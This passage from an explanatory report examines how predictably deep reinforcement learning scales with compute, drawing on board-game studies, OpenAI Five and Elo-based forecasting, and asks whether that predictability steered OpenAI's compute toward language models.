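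AlphaZero also uses compute during play to search before every move. On the 9 × 9 board, Jones varied the search from 1 to 512 positions and found that with ten times more training compute, an agent could reach the same strength using about one-fifteenth of the compute during play. A developer can therefore train an agent less and let it search longer if it will play only a few games, but should train it longer if it will play millions. Similarly, a developer with many users may train a small language model on extra text.

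### Connect Four and Pentago

Neumann and Gros looked for the same pattern in Connect Four and Pentago. In Connect Four, players drop tokens into an upright grid and try to make a line of four. In Pentago, they try to make a line of five and rotate a quarter of the board after every move. The researchers trained each configuration with six seeds and mostly kept the software's default settings. Both the average ratings over seeds and the ratings of the best agents again rose linearly with the logarithm of compute until the agents approached perfect play.

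Strength grew as C^0.55 in both games. When training was long enough not to limit the agents, it grew with the number of parameters as N^0.88 in Connect Four and N^0.87 in Pentago. Setting N^0.88 proportional to C^0.55 gives the best network size for a compute budget:

N ∝ C^(0.55/0.88) ≈ C^0.62.

The best sizes in the experiments matched this prediction closely. The compute exponents were much lower than in Hex, as this comparison shows:

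| | Elo points per tenfold compute | Expected score with twice the opponent's compute | Compute advantage needed to score 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | about 500 | 70% | 6 times |
| Random-number model | 400 | 67% | 9 times |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 59% | 54 times |

Using the Hex slope to estimate the compute needed for Connect Four would give about a ninth of the right amount. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference between the slopes. It might come from the games or from the networks, since Jones varied both depth and width, while Neumann and Gros varied only width.

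They also measured the networks' prediction errors on positions that a perfect solver had labelled. These errors poorly predicted how playing strength would scale, so a lab could not forecast an agent's loss, as it would for a language model, and assume that strength would improve as loss fell.

Neumann and Gros were cautious about extending their law for network size to harder games. If it applied to Go, chess and shogi, DeepMind's champion-level AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used networks up to a hundred times too small for their training compute. But those games are much larger, and DeepMind used a different type of network. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that offers some evidence of regular progress in chess and Go. In that study, the Elo ratings of historical programs, including some that did not learn, rose steadily with the logarithm of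 compute.

### Larger networks that play worse

Two more board games did not follow the pattern. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports that agents for Checkers and Oware, a game of capturing seeds, became stronger as their networks grew to a certain size, but played worse with networks larger than that. The Oware agents had not reached perfect play, since agents trained with other settings earned higher ratings.

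The likely explanation starts with how often each position occurs. In Connect Four and Pentago, the n-th most common position has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/n, much like words in a language. Agents learn common positions best, and in these games those are mostly openings. In Checkers and Oware, players remove pieces until one side has none left. Many different games therefore end in the same few nearly empty positions. These endings are also common, although a simple search can usually find the right move.

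Larger Oware networks were better at predicting results from endgame positions but worse at predicting them from openings. The largest network first improved on openings and later got worse. Neumann and Gros suspect that endgame positions are easier to retain because their outcomes are already decided, whereas the value of an opening keeps changing as the agent's play changes. This explanation must be incomplete, since removing late positions from the training data did not solve the problem. A forecaster who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen a steady upward trend and no sign of the reversal.

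### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is far more complicated than any of these board games. Two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base in a match of about 45 minutes. Each hero acts about 20,000 times per match, typically with between 8,000 and 80,000 possible actions each time. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI Five learned the game by playing against itself, with a copy of one network controlling each hero. It played a restricted version with 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

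Training began on 30 June 2018. In August the agent lost two matches against professionals at The International, the game's main tournament. On 13 April 2019, after using 770 ± 50 PF-days of compute, it beat the world champions, OG, two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public.

That figure counts only the computation that adjusted the network, which accounted for about 30% of the cost. Running the network during games and running the games each cost about as much. The figure also leaves out smaller experiments and abandoned attempts.

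In its announcement of the victory, OpenAI (2019) attributed the improvement since August to eight times more training compute. The new version beat the August one in 99.9% of games. If Dota had the same slope as Hex, eight times the compute would give a score of only about 93%. Dota's slope could be steeper, but other things had also changed. Three days after the agent's last match at The International, the team enlarged the network from 44 million to 157 million parameters. They also compared the two agents on the latest version of Dota, which the older one had not trained on. The project as a whole made great progress, but a forecaster can't tell from this result how much of it came from compute.

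The team changed the agent so often because Valve, the company behind Dota, kept releasing new versions of the game, and the researchers themselves kept adding items, actions and information that the agent could use. Retraining from scratch each time would have been too expensive, so they developed a method called surgery, which alters a network while preserving what it has learned.

A simple case is adding units to a layer. Suppose the layer's output is *y*, and the next layer computes *z* = *Wy* + *b*. Surgery adds new outputs *u*, which start with random values, and gives them a weight of zero in the next layer:

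*z* = *Wy* + 0·*u* + *b*.

At first *z* is unchanged, so the agent plays as well as before. Further training can then change the zeros and put the new units to use. The team performed more than twenty of these operations in ten months.

This makes the agent's learning curve hard to use for forecasting. Berner and colleagues tracked its skill with TrueSkill, a rating similar to Elo. Random play scores 0, and a lead of about 8.3 points means winning 80% of games. The curve bends at around 600 PF-days, which they attribute partly to introducing a major new version of Dota and a new action, buyback, at about that point. Earlier agents were at a disadvantage because the tests used the final version of the game. A curve fitted to the earlier points could not have predicted a bend caused by a later change to the game.

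### The cheaper second run

After retiring OpenAI Five, the team trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch, using the final game, network and code from the beginning. Training took two months and 150 ± 5 PF-days of compute, about a fifth of the compute used for the first agent. Rerun beat the final OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games and was still improving when the team stopped training it.

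In the random-number model, a player needs 49 times its opponent's compute to win 98% of games. Rerun did so with about a fifth of its opponent's compute. Dota may not follow that model, but the comparison suggests how much a better training recipe and a fresh start helped. The first agent had also levelled off at a lower skill than Rerun reached, so repeated surgery may have held it back.

The team could not have spent 150 PF-days instead of 770 in June 2018, because the final version of Dota did not exist yet and they had not worked out the settings and network design that Rerun used. Berner and colleagues call this shortcut "impossible" because they learned what they needed for the second run from the long first one. Surgery was still a sensible choice, since starting a new two-month run for each of twenty changes would have taken 40 months and about 3,000 PF-days.

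Under the final recipe, agents could use every item from the start, and one item, Divine Rapier, sometimes made them worse. A hero who dies drops this powerful weapon, and an enemy can pick it up. The team thinks this made rewards too variable for the agent to estimate reliably. OpenAI Five did not have this problem, perhaps because it got the item only after its heroes had begun sharing all their rewards. The order in which an agent meets parts of a game can therefore affect how well it learns, which makes it harder to predict the outcome of a large run from a list of its settings.

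Berner and colleagues wrongly expected that they could easily add more heroes, because going from 5 to 18 had barely slowed training. They spent several weeks training with up to 25. The new heroes reached about the 95th percentile of human players but were not improving fast enough to reach professional level before the match against OG. They later tested a pool of 80 heroes in early training and found that it slowed learning by only about 20%. They hypothesized that a full-size run would also need about 20% more time, but noted that the slowdown could get worse later in training.

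### Eight times the batch

The team also ran small experiments to measure the benefit of more hardware. They increased the batch size, which is the amount of game experience used for each update to the network, and added machines to play more games at the same time. With a batch of 983,000 time steps, the size used for Rerun, the agent reached a TrueSkill rating of 175 about 2.5 times as fast as with the baseline of 123,000, which is one-eighth the size.

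Training with eight times as many machines reached the same skill in 1/2.5 of the time, so it used 3.2 times as much compute. The team estimated that Rerun would have taken five months instead of two with the smaller batch. However, the comparison used a skill score of 175, which agents reach early in training. A simple hand-written program scored about 105, and the version that beat OG scored 254. The speedup seemed to grow as the agents improved, so it might have come closer to eightfold later, but Berner and colleagues call their results inconclusive for most of the training run. They also did not retune the learning rate for each batch size.

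Chance mattered less here than in many of the HalfCheetah experiments. Across four repeats of the baseline, ratings varied by about 2 points, a gap that gives the better agent roughly a 58% chance of winning. But the benefit of extra hardware depended heavily on how the team used it. With fewer machines playing games, the chips that trained the network had to reuse each piece of experience. Using it two or three times could halve the speed of learning. In a run that used it about six times, the agent never reached a rating of 75, staying well below the hand-written program. A lab that bought more training chips without adding machines to play the games could have spent more and ended up with a worse agent.

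### What a lab could have known

The board games show that trial-and-error learning can scale predictably. In Hex, a lab could have trained agents on small boards, forecast the compute needed for a larger one and been roughly right. But these results came too late to guide decisions in 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3. Jones published his Hex study in 2021, and the work on Connect Four and Pentago followed in 2022. A large lab could easily have afforded 500 GPU-hours of training several years earlier, but researchers had not yet done the experiments, or had not recognized the straight lines in their Elo charts as scaling laws.

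The board-game runs were also tiny. The largest Hex runs used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, and OpenAI Five used more than 600,000 times as much. Nobody has shown that the same trends hold at that scale in a complex video game, where no perfect player exists to anchor the ratings and the game may change during training.

None of these studies showed how much compute a different game would need. Jones came closest, but he extrapolated only between sizes of the same game. Connect Four and Pentago have matching exponents, which suggests that some games may share a slope, but Hex has a much steeper one, and the trend reversed in Checkers and Oware. Even with the right slope, a lab would need test runs in the new game to find where the line begins. By contrast, Kaplan and colleagues found that one trend in language-model loss carried over to several kinds of text.

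A lab also cannot tell from an Elo forecast how strong its agent needs to be. It can rate new agents against its old ones, but it has to test them against the world champions to place the champions on the same scale. OpenAI learned in August 2018 that its agent was not strong enough, and it could not tell from its own ratings how much more training the agent needed. Once an agent is strong enough, further improvement may have little practical value. Fogelson and colleagues note that chess programs may keep improving over many orders of magnitude of compute, but a cheap smartphone can already beat any human player.

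## Payoff from compute when an agent is scored in points

Most deep RL tasks have no opponent, so researchers score the agent in points. People call such tasks erratic partly because scores vary between random seeds, but also because a curve fitted to small runs may fail at larger scale and a curve for one task may not apply to another. The last two reasons matter more to an investor.

### Measuring skill in compute

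In the shooting game StarPilot, points rise much faster than skill at some stages, so the learning curve is uneven. Hilton and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring skill in compute instead of points. They trained a family of networks of different sizes and defined an agent's intrinsic performance as the least compute any network in the family needs to match the agent's average return.

Suppose an agent needs at least 4 units of training compute to average 10 points, and at least 6 to average 20. An agent that averages 10 points has an intrinsic performance of 4, even if its own training used 8 units because its network was too small. Doubling the return from 10 to 20 points raises intrinsic performance by only 50%.

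The team tried this on three computer-generated video games (StarPilot, CoinRun and FruitBot), on a one-against-one version of Dota 2, and on a simple task in which the agent earns a point for each handwritten digit it labels correctly. After an initial period of training, all of them roughly followed the same formula:

I^(−β) = (N_c / N)^α_N + (E_c / E)^α_E

I is intrinsic performance, N the number of parameters and E the number of interactions, or steps the agent takes in its environment. The other symbols are fitted constants. The formula has nearly the same form as Kaplan and colleagues' law for language models limited by both size and data. If compute C is proportional to N × E, the best network size is

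N ∝ C^(1/(1 + α_N/α_E)).

The exponent was between 0.40 and 0.65 for the three video games, about 0.76 for Dota 2 and between 0.66 and 0.80 for the digits. Hilton and colleagues warn against relying on the exact values because they measured several budgets from a single training run, which can distort exponents, and chose video games with unusually steady learning curves.

A lab could use this law to divide a compute budget between a larger network and longer training, but not to forecast the score the agent will reach. By definition, the best agent at each budget has an intrinsic performance equal to its compute, so ten times the compute always gives ten times the intrinsic performance. Nobody knows how many points that is until an agent has scored them. The law can forecast only which other combinations of network size and training length would reach a score that some agent has already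 reached. For example, the researchers estimated that an infinitely wide network would match their largest StarPilot network's final score in about half as many interactions.

Two tasks had a more informative measure. In CoinRun, the agent gets 10 points if it reaches a coin and nothing otherwise. The number of failures per success fell with compute C as C^(−0.40) on easy levels and C^(−0.48) on hard ones. By the easy-level fit, ten times the compute would lower a failure rate of 10% to about 4%. In Dota 2, the TrueSkill rating was also a useful measure, except at high ratings, where the agents seemed to approach a ceiling. The team fitted these trends to finished runs and did not test them on a larger one.

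### The cost of waiting for a reward

Dota 2 and digit labelling had similar exponents but very different coefficients. For a network of the same size, the compute-optimal training run was about 2,000 times longer on Dota 2 than on the digits. Among the models that Henighan and colleagues trained to predict text and images, the corresponding gap between language and small images was about 20-fold. A lab that used the digit curve to plan a Dota 2 agent would get the trend about right but greatly underestimate the training needed.

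Delayed rewards may explain much of this gap. An agent that labels a digit learns immediately whether it was right. In Dota 2, the reward for a good move may come minutes later, after hundreds of other actions, so the training algorithm can't easily identify which actions led to it.

Hilton and colleagues isolated this effect by making the digit task artificially harder. Each reward still came at once, but the algorithm also credited every action with the rewards that followed, multiplying the weight by γ for each further step. They defined the horizon h, roughly the number of steps over which the algorithm spreads credit, by γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1). The digits are independent of each other, so the later rewards tell the algorithm nothing about the action and only add noise. If each reward has variance σ², the extra variance is

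σ²(γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + …) = σ²(h − 1)²/(4h).

This is zero when h is 1 and close to σ²h/4 when h is large. It is 15.5σ² at a horizon of 64 and 63.5σ² at 256. Each correction to the network is an average over a batch of experience, so four times the variance requires a batch four times as large for an equally accurate correction. The number of interactions needed to reach a given level of skill should therefore be a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to h.

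The experiments agreed well with this prediction at long horizons, but less well at short horizons and for large networks. A longer horizon mainly changed the coefficient of the scaling law and left the exponent much the same. Delay is therefore a plausible cause of the gap between Dota 2 and the digit task, but in the digit task the agent never has to search for a reward, and its actions don't affect what it sees next.

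Delay causes a different problem for algorithms like DDPG that learn from their own estimates of future reward, because errors in those estimates build up over the length of the task. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in offline RL, where an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour. They trained four standard methods on up to a billion recorded steps, about 1,000 times the usual amount, in four long simulated robot tasks such as rearranging cubes and walking through a giant maze. None of the methods solved all four tasks, and success rates often levelled off far below 100%. Networks up to 35 times larger helped on some tasks but did not solve the problem.

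Shortening the chain of estimates helped much more. In a task with 512 steps, an algorithm that corrects each estimate using the next one has to pass information through 512 links. If it uses the estimate 64 steps ahead, there are only 8. Such changes substantially improved the scaling curves, so some of the plateaus were limits of particular algorithms. Extrapolating the flat curves would have underestimated what the same data could achieve. However, *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that an algorithm trained only on short segments may be unable to tell the best strategy from a worse one, even with unlimited data.

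### A tournament without opponents

Zheng and colleagues aimed to forecast performance itself. They used StarPilot and Craftax, a game in which an agent explores, fights enemies and descends through a series of levels. Neither game has an opposing player, so they compared agents in a tournament. Every agent played the same 1,024 generated versions of the game, and in each version, the higher-scoring agent of any pair counted as the winner. They converted the win rates into Elo ratings and set the rating for random play to zero.

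These ratings depend only on which agent scored higher, so squaring every score would change the learning curve but not the ratings. *When Agents Slow Down* similarly argues for using Elo on open-ended tasks for language-model agents, because a raw score on such tasks has no stable meaning as compute grows.

The study used one fairly simple algorithm, A2C, and made its forecasts in stages:

1. At budgets from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ FLOP, the researchers tried 49 combinations of batch size and learning rate on four network sizes. They fitted power laws to the best settings at up to 10¹⁶ FLOP and tested them at 10¹⁷. The predicted settings scored 32.0 in StarPilot, where the best settings scored 32.3, and 63.5 in Craftax, where the best scored 64.8.
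2. Using those laws (refitted with the 10¹⁷ results), they trained networks of several sizes at budgets from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP, with ten seeds each. The best size grew as about C^0.44 in both games.
3. They drew a straight line through the best Elo rating at each budget against the logarithm of compute. The slope was 241 points per tenfold increase in StarPilot and 224 in Craftax.
4. They tested the size and Elo forecasts at 10¹⁸ FLOP by training a range of sizes. At 10¹⁹ they trained only the predicted size, again with ten seeds.

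The predicted network at 10¹⁸ FLOP was 31% too large in StarPilot and 3% too large in Craftax. This cost only 8 and 25 Elo points. The forecasts of the ratings themselves were less accurate:

| Test | Predicted Elo | Actual Elo | Error in Elo | Error in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot, 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1,151.5 | 1,110.7 | +40.8 | +5.8 |
| Craftax, 10¹⁸ FLOP | 2,043.0 | 2,087.5 | −44.5 | −6.4 |
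| StarPilot, 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1,392.5 | 1,312.3 | +80.2 | +11.3 |
| Craftax, 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2,266.8 | 2,185.9 | +80.9 | +11.4 |

Straight lines fitted to the same agents' average return made much worse predictions than those fitted to Elo. On StarPilot, the line matched the small runs but extrapolated poorly. On Craftax, it didn't match even the small runs, and its error at 10¹⁸ FLOP was huge. The researchers tried no other shape of curve for the return, so the comparison shows only that Elo follows a straight line better, and another curve might still forecast the return.

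The large Craftax run reached 54.0% on the benchmark, compared with a previous best published result of 20.6%, but it used 135 billion frames of experience to the earlier agent's 4 billion.

### What an 80-point miss means

To turn an Elo error into a win rate, imagine a match between the real StarPilot agent and one exactly as strong as the forecast. The forecast agent is 80.2 points ahead, so its expected score is

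1 / (1 + 10^(−80.2/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.630) = 61.3%.

If the forecast were perfect, the match would be even, at 50%, so the error is the difference from 50%, which is 11.3 percentage points. By the same calculation, 40.8 Elo points correspond to 5.8 percentage points.

An 11-point error looks larger when converted to compute. At 241 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, 80.2 points correspond to 10^(80.2/241), or about 2.2 times the compute. The figure for Craftax is 2.3. Both agents therefore performed only as well as the forecast line predicts for less than half the compute they used.

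Both forecasts at 10¹⁹ FLOP were also too high, which may mean that the curves were starting to flatten. In Craftax, with the network size chosen by the scaling law, Elo rose by 123 points between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, rather than the 224 implied by the slope. In StarPilot, it rose by 210 instead of 241. The shortfall could also come from a poor choice of network or settings at 10¹⁹ FLOP, where the researchers tried no alternatives. Either way, extending these lines by another factor of 100 would be risky.

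The forecast also took a lot of compute for its size. With five seeds per combination, the search for settings at 10¹⁷ FLOP alone took 980 runs, or about ten times the compute of a single run at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The same search would take little compute compared with a much larger RL run, but the forecast would then have to extrapolate much further.

### When a smaller network overtakes a larger one

The straight line for Craftax starts above a range of compute in which the trend briefly reversed. The larger of two networks did better at 10¹⁴ FLOP, the smaller did better at 3 × 10¹⁴, and the larger did better again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues excluded the 10¹⁴ results when they fitted the laws for Craftax's training settings.

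The researchers conjecture that the reversal comes from a detail of the game. On most levels, an agent has to defeat eight enemies before the door to the next level opens. On the first level the door is always open, but it is inside a mountain and hard to reach. Agents learn to fight first because it is easier. Later they learn to reach the door, which earns more, and they stop fighting because they no longer need to. An agent that swaps one skill for another doesn't need a larger network, so the smaller network has the advantage of getting more experience for the same compute. The agents' success rates at fighting and at entering the dungeon changed as this account predicts.

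They connect it to a problem that Schaul, Borsa and colleagues describe in *Ray Interference* (2019). In the study's simplest example, an agent sees one of two situations and has to choose the matching action. J is its chance of choosing correctly in one of them. An agent trained by RL learns only when it happens to choose correctly, so it learns at a rate proportional to J(1 − J). If a teacher showed it the right answer every time, the rate would be proportional to 1 − J. When J is 0.01, these values are 0.0099 and 0.99, so the RL agent learns a hundred times more slowly.

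The two situations also share a parameter, so improving in one can make the agent worse in the other. The skill that starts ahead improves at the other's expense. After mastering the first skill, the agent has to learn the second from a very low J, and its total score stays almost flat for a long time. The plateau disappears if the agent learns from correct answers, or if the two situations share no parameters. With eight situations, most learning curves looked like staircases, and each step took exponentially longer than the last.

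A forecaster who fitted a curve to one of these plateaus would predict no further progress, and one who fitted it to a climb would predict too much. Schaul and colleagues add that averaging over many runs tends to hide the plateaus, and that many complex tasks don't seem to have them.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that some environments may have no scaling law. In Craftax, unlocking one door was apparently enough to reverse the trend, and the forecast held only because this happened at a small scale. If a similar change of skills had occurred between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, there might have been no sign of it in the smaller runs.

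### The cost of reaching a known score

Another group of studies forecasts how much experience and compute an agent needs to reach a score chosen in advance. These studies cover value-based methods, which learn to estimate the future reward of each action. Such methods can learn from the same experience many times, so a developer can use more compute to reduce the amount of experience needed. The update ratio, σ, is the number of updates per new step of experience.

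Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, found that the experience needed to reach a fixed score follows

D(σ) = D_min + (b/σ)^a,

where D_min is the amount the agent needs however often it reuses its experience, and a and b are fitted constants. In an invented case, D_min is 200,000 steps, a is 0.5 and the second term is 800,000 steps when σ is 1:

| Updates per step (σ) | Steps needed | Relative compute, with the same batch size |
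|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 4 | 600,000 | 2.4 |
| 16 | 400,000 | 6.4 |

A developer whose robot is slow or fragile might use 6.4 times the compute to avoid 600,000 steps. The best batch size and learning rate also shrink predictably as σ grows. Rybkin and colleagues tested their laws on 12 simulated control tasks from three collections, using three algorithms, and report that the fits held for update ratios and budgets left out of the fitting. For the batch size and learning rate, they used the same exponent for all the tasks in a collection but a separate coefficient for each task.

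Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, added network size to the formula as a third term, (c/N)^d. On four difficult tasks with simulated bodies, the formula's predictions of how much experience an agent needs were typically off by 10.0% for the combinations of network size and updates used in the fit, 14.9% for combinations between them and 18.0% for combinations beyond them. Dividing extra compute between network size and updates worked better than using it all on one. On average, enlarging only the network took 11% more experience than dividing the compute, and increasing only the updates took 26% more. The best division varied by task, since some tasks need a larger network before the agent starts to learn and others benefit more from extra updates.

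These forecasts are useful, but like intrinsic performance, they don't predict what score a larger budget will produce. To fit a curve for a score of 500, researchers need runs that have already reached 500. For larger budgets, both studies predict how to divide the budget between compute and experience, but only assume that the score will rise. Fu and colleagues write that the irregularity of scores "makes designing a general law impossible".

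### Unpredictable or badly measured?

StarPilot is the best evidence that bad measurement was part of the problem. Zheng and colleagues rated the same agents in two ways, and a straight line extrapolated one rating much better than the other. In CoinRun, switching from points to failures per success was enough to reveal a power law.

Sometimes even the raw score rises smoothly with compute. Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, found this for the average score of RL agents trained with up to 10¹⁷ FLOP on NetHack, a notoriously hard dungeon game, though they ran only one seed for each combination of network size and compute budget. They suspect this happens only when the score rewards progress fairly often.

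The smooth curve was still of little use for planning. Extending it to the average human score of 127,000 points implies a run of about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, 5 million times the largest budget tested. The recommended network size for that run is 4.4 billion parameters under one method of fitting the data and 67 billion under another.

The team did test its forecasts for agents that imitate recorded games of NetHack. Training these agents resembles pretraining because they learn to predict the recorded player's next action from a fixed dataset. At roughly seven times the largest amount of compute used in the fit, the loss matched the forecast almost perfectly, and agents trained to test the score forecasts scored slightly higher than predicted. The score in this game was therefore regular enough to forecast, at least when the data stayed fixed.

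Another option is to keep the raw score and fit a more flexible curve. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, joined several power laws with smooth bends and extrapolated results for StarPilot and another video game, Heist. A curve with one bend has six constants to fit, and each further bend adds three. With enough bends the curve can match any smooth set of points, so a good fit is weak evidence that it will predict larger runs correctly. The small runs also have to reach a bend before they can be used to estimate the curve's path after it. The manager in the invented example had four test runs, too few to fit even one bend.

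In 2019 a large lab already had enough compute to make better measurements with a study like the one by Zheng and colleagues. A run of 10¹⁹ FLOP is about 0.12 PF-days, and OpenAI Five used 770, so the study would have needed only a small part of the compute used for Dota. Researchers in 2020 still couldn't forecast such scores because they had neither the method nor the results, but this didn't mean that forecasting would always be impossible.

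But some of the unpredictability comes from the tasks and the learning process. Changing how an agent is scored would not remove the 2,000-fold difference in training length between Dota 2 and digit labelling, or stop an agent from dropping one skill to learn another.

Elo also makes the forecast less useful to a buyer. Suppose one agent scores 11 on nine levels out of ten and 0 on the last, while another scores 10 on every level. The first has a lower average, 9.9, but it wins 90% of the comparisons, so its Elo rating is 382 points higher. The manager wanted an agent that could score 35 out of 40. She could learn from a good Elo forecast that the large run will probably produce a better agent than her test runs did, but she would still have to do the run to find out whether it scores 35.

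## How far predictability steered compute at the labs, 2018 to 2023

The last premise of the investment argument is that labs moved compute to language models because they could forecast the payoff there and couldn't in deep RL. No lab has published the budget documents that would show this directly. The best evidence is about OpenAI, which ran large projects in both areas. Its researchers wrote about them at the time, and its leaders testified about them in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company.

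### What OpenAI did before it published the law

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | OpenAI starts its Dota 2 project |
| May 2018 | It publishes a study of how fast training compute is growing |
| June 2018 | It begins training OpenAI Five |
| February 2019 | It announces GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters |
| March 2019 | It sets up a for-profit arm to raise money |
| April 2019 | OpenAI Five beats the world champions |
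| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI |
| January 2020 | Kaplan and colleagues publish their scaling laws |
| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes GPT-3 |
| October 2020 | It ends its robotics research |
| August 2022 | It finishes training GPT-4 |
| March 2023 | It releases GPT-4 |

OpenAI was already spending heavily on compute, and arranging to spend far more, before it published any scaling curve for language models. Greg Brockman, its president, testified that compute cost the company about $30 million in 2017 and would cost about $50 billion in 2026, according to Sina's *OpenAI总裁：今年预计在算力上花费500亿美元* (2026). The 2026 figure includes the cost of serving users. Sam Altman, the chief executive, testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Both men were defending that structure in court,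 so they had reason to stress the company's need for compute. But the dates support them on this point, since OpenAI created its for-profit arm ten months before the scaling-law paper came out.

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) is useful because it was written without hindsight. In it, the company calculated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Danny Hernandez wrote the study, according to AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018). They wrote that within many domains "more compute seems to lead predictably to better performance". They gave no formula for this and didn't single out language. Their most prominent example of a very large run was AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go player, which learned by deep RL.

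In 2018, OpenAI already believed that more compute improved results in a loosely predictable way, including in RL.

### How large the runs were

GPT-3 used only a little more compute than the RL runs before it. One would expect a much larger gap if the scaling law had led labs to commit far more compute.

| Run | Training | Compute (PF-days) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | Deep RL | about 1,700 |
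| OpenAI Five, 2018–2019 | Deep RL | 770 |
| Largest model in the scaling-law experiments | Pretraining | about 14 |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Pretraining | about 3,650 |
| Gopher, 2020 | Pretraining | about 6,700 |

The AlphaGo Zero figure comes from OpenAI's 2018 study, which estimated that training the image classifier AlexNet took about 0.0058 PF-days and AlphaGo Zero took 300,000 times that. For GPT-3, the usual formula gives 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens, or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. The 14 PF-days figure is for a model with 1.5 billion parameters at the default settings Kaplan and colleagues used.

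GPT-3 therefore took nearly five times as much compute as OpenAI Five. The difference in cost was smaller, because the 770 PF-days cover only about 30% of OpenAI Five's cost. Counting the rest brings OpenAI Five to the equivalent of about 2,600 PF-days, and GPT-3 cost only about 1.4 times that, ignoring changes in chip prices. AlphaGo Zero's figure may count different things again, but GPT-3 probably used no more than a few times its compute. On the trend OpenAI described in 2018, the largest run should have grown more than 500-fold between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3.

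OpenAI's largest training runs shifted from reinforcement learning to language-model pretraining. In 2019, its biggest language models used a small fraction of the compute that went to Dota 2. By mid-2020, its largest run was a language model, and through 2023 it trained no other game-playing agent on the scale of OpenAI Five, its Dota 2 agent.

### What Dota taught OpenAI about scale

In June 2025 Brockman told John Collison, host of the podcast Cheeky Pint, that OpenAI had first noticed in its Dota 2 work that scale works, without having set out to prove it. Two researchers trained a small agent on 16 processor cores, then on 32. After that, it seemed to Brockman that every week they had doubled the number of cores again and the agent had become twice as good. He kept expecting the improvement to stop, but "it just never did."

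He told the court nearly the same story a year later, according to The Verge's *Brockman talks Dota 2* (2026). If the story is accurate, OpenAI learned to trust compute from reinforcement learning, the same kind of training it supposedly moved away from because the results were erratic.

This account warrants caution, partly because Brockman was looking back eight years and gave no unit for "twice as good". For the later five-hero agent, eight times the hardware gave Berner and colleagues only a 2.5-fold speedup early in training. The weekly doublings can't have lasted long. PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2* gives OpenAI Five's hardware as 256 GPUs and 128,000 processor cores. Reaching that core count from 16 takes 13 doublings, or three months at one a week, but about ten months passed between the first agent's appearance at a tournament in August 2017 and the start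 of OpenAI Five's training.

A Y Combinator interview from the time, *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros*, supports the general picture. Szymon Sidor, one of the two researchers, described the project as developing large-scale reinforcement learning and said most of the work was engineering on algorithms that OpenAI had already implemented.

Brockman's second lesson from Dota fits the investment argument much better. At the start he had set dates by which the agent would beat particular players. After the agent missed the first date, he decided that a manager can schedule experiments and new features but not results.

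His example was the 2017 tournament, where the agent lost a game to a professional who used an item it had never trained with. The team added the item overnight and restarted training. The new agent learned to bait its opponents by taking damage at the start of each match. It seemed broken until a semi-professional player moved in to finish it off and lost. The team combined this agent with the older one, which played the opening better, and the combined agent beat the top-ranked player.

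Nobody could have budgeted for that sequence of events. OpenAI knew that more compute would probably help, but not which player the agent would beat by which month. A pretraining curve does provide a number in advance, although that number is a loss in nats. Brockman presented the unpredictability to Collison as how deep learning works in general, not as a defect of RL or a reason to abandon it, and he kept the project going for almost two more years.

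Two months after the podcast, Brockman traced OpenAI's thinking to a different experiment, the "sentiment neuron" of 2017, in an interview summarized in TBPN Digest's *Greg Brockman traces OpenAI's journey from GPT-1 to GPT-5* (2025). OpenAI had trained a network to predict the next token of Amazon reviews and found that it had also learned to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones as well as the best specialized systems. Neither this account nor the earlier one begins with a scaling law. The two are compatible, since a lab can learn from one project that compute helps and from another that text prediction yields useful skills.

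### When OpenAI had the curve

A publication date is weak evidence of when people inside a company knew something. Kaplan and colleagues mention in a footnote that they had completed their work before the paper by Rosenfeld and colleagues appeared. The Rosenfeld paper came out in late September 2019, so OpenAI had its main results at least four months before the public did. Its researchers were still revising the text after that, because they cite work from October.

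WebText2 includes links posted up to October 2018, so the experiments that used it came later. That leaves a window of about a year, in the middle of which OpenAI announced GPT-2, created its for-profit arm and closed the deal with Microsoft. Some of the curve may have existed by July 2019. It probably didn't influence GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on the older version of the dataset. But GPT-2 came in four sizes, and its loss was still falling at the largest, which gave a reason to try larger models.

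Language models and RL are also hard to describe as rival camps, because some of the same people worked on both. In December 2018 Sam McCandlish, Kaplan, Amodei and the Dota team published a study of how large a training batch can usefully be. McCandlish and Kaplan later led the scaling-law paper, where they used that study to correct their compute figures for inefficient batch sizes. Amodei guided the work, and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who had also co-written the Dota paper, commented on drafts. The decision-makers had therefore seen both the language-model curves and the RL results first-hand and could compare them.

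### Did the law set the size of GPT-3?

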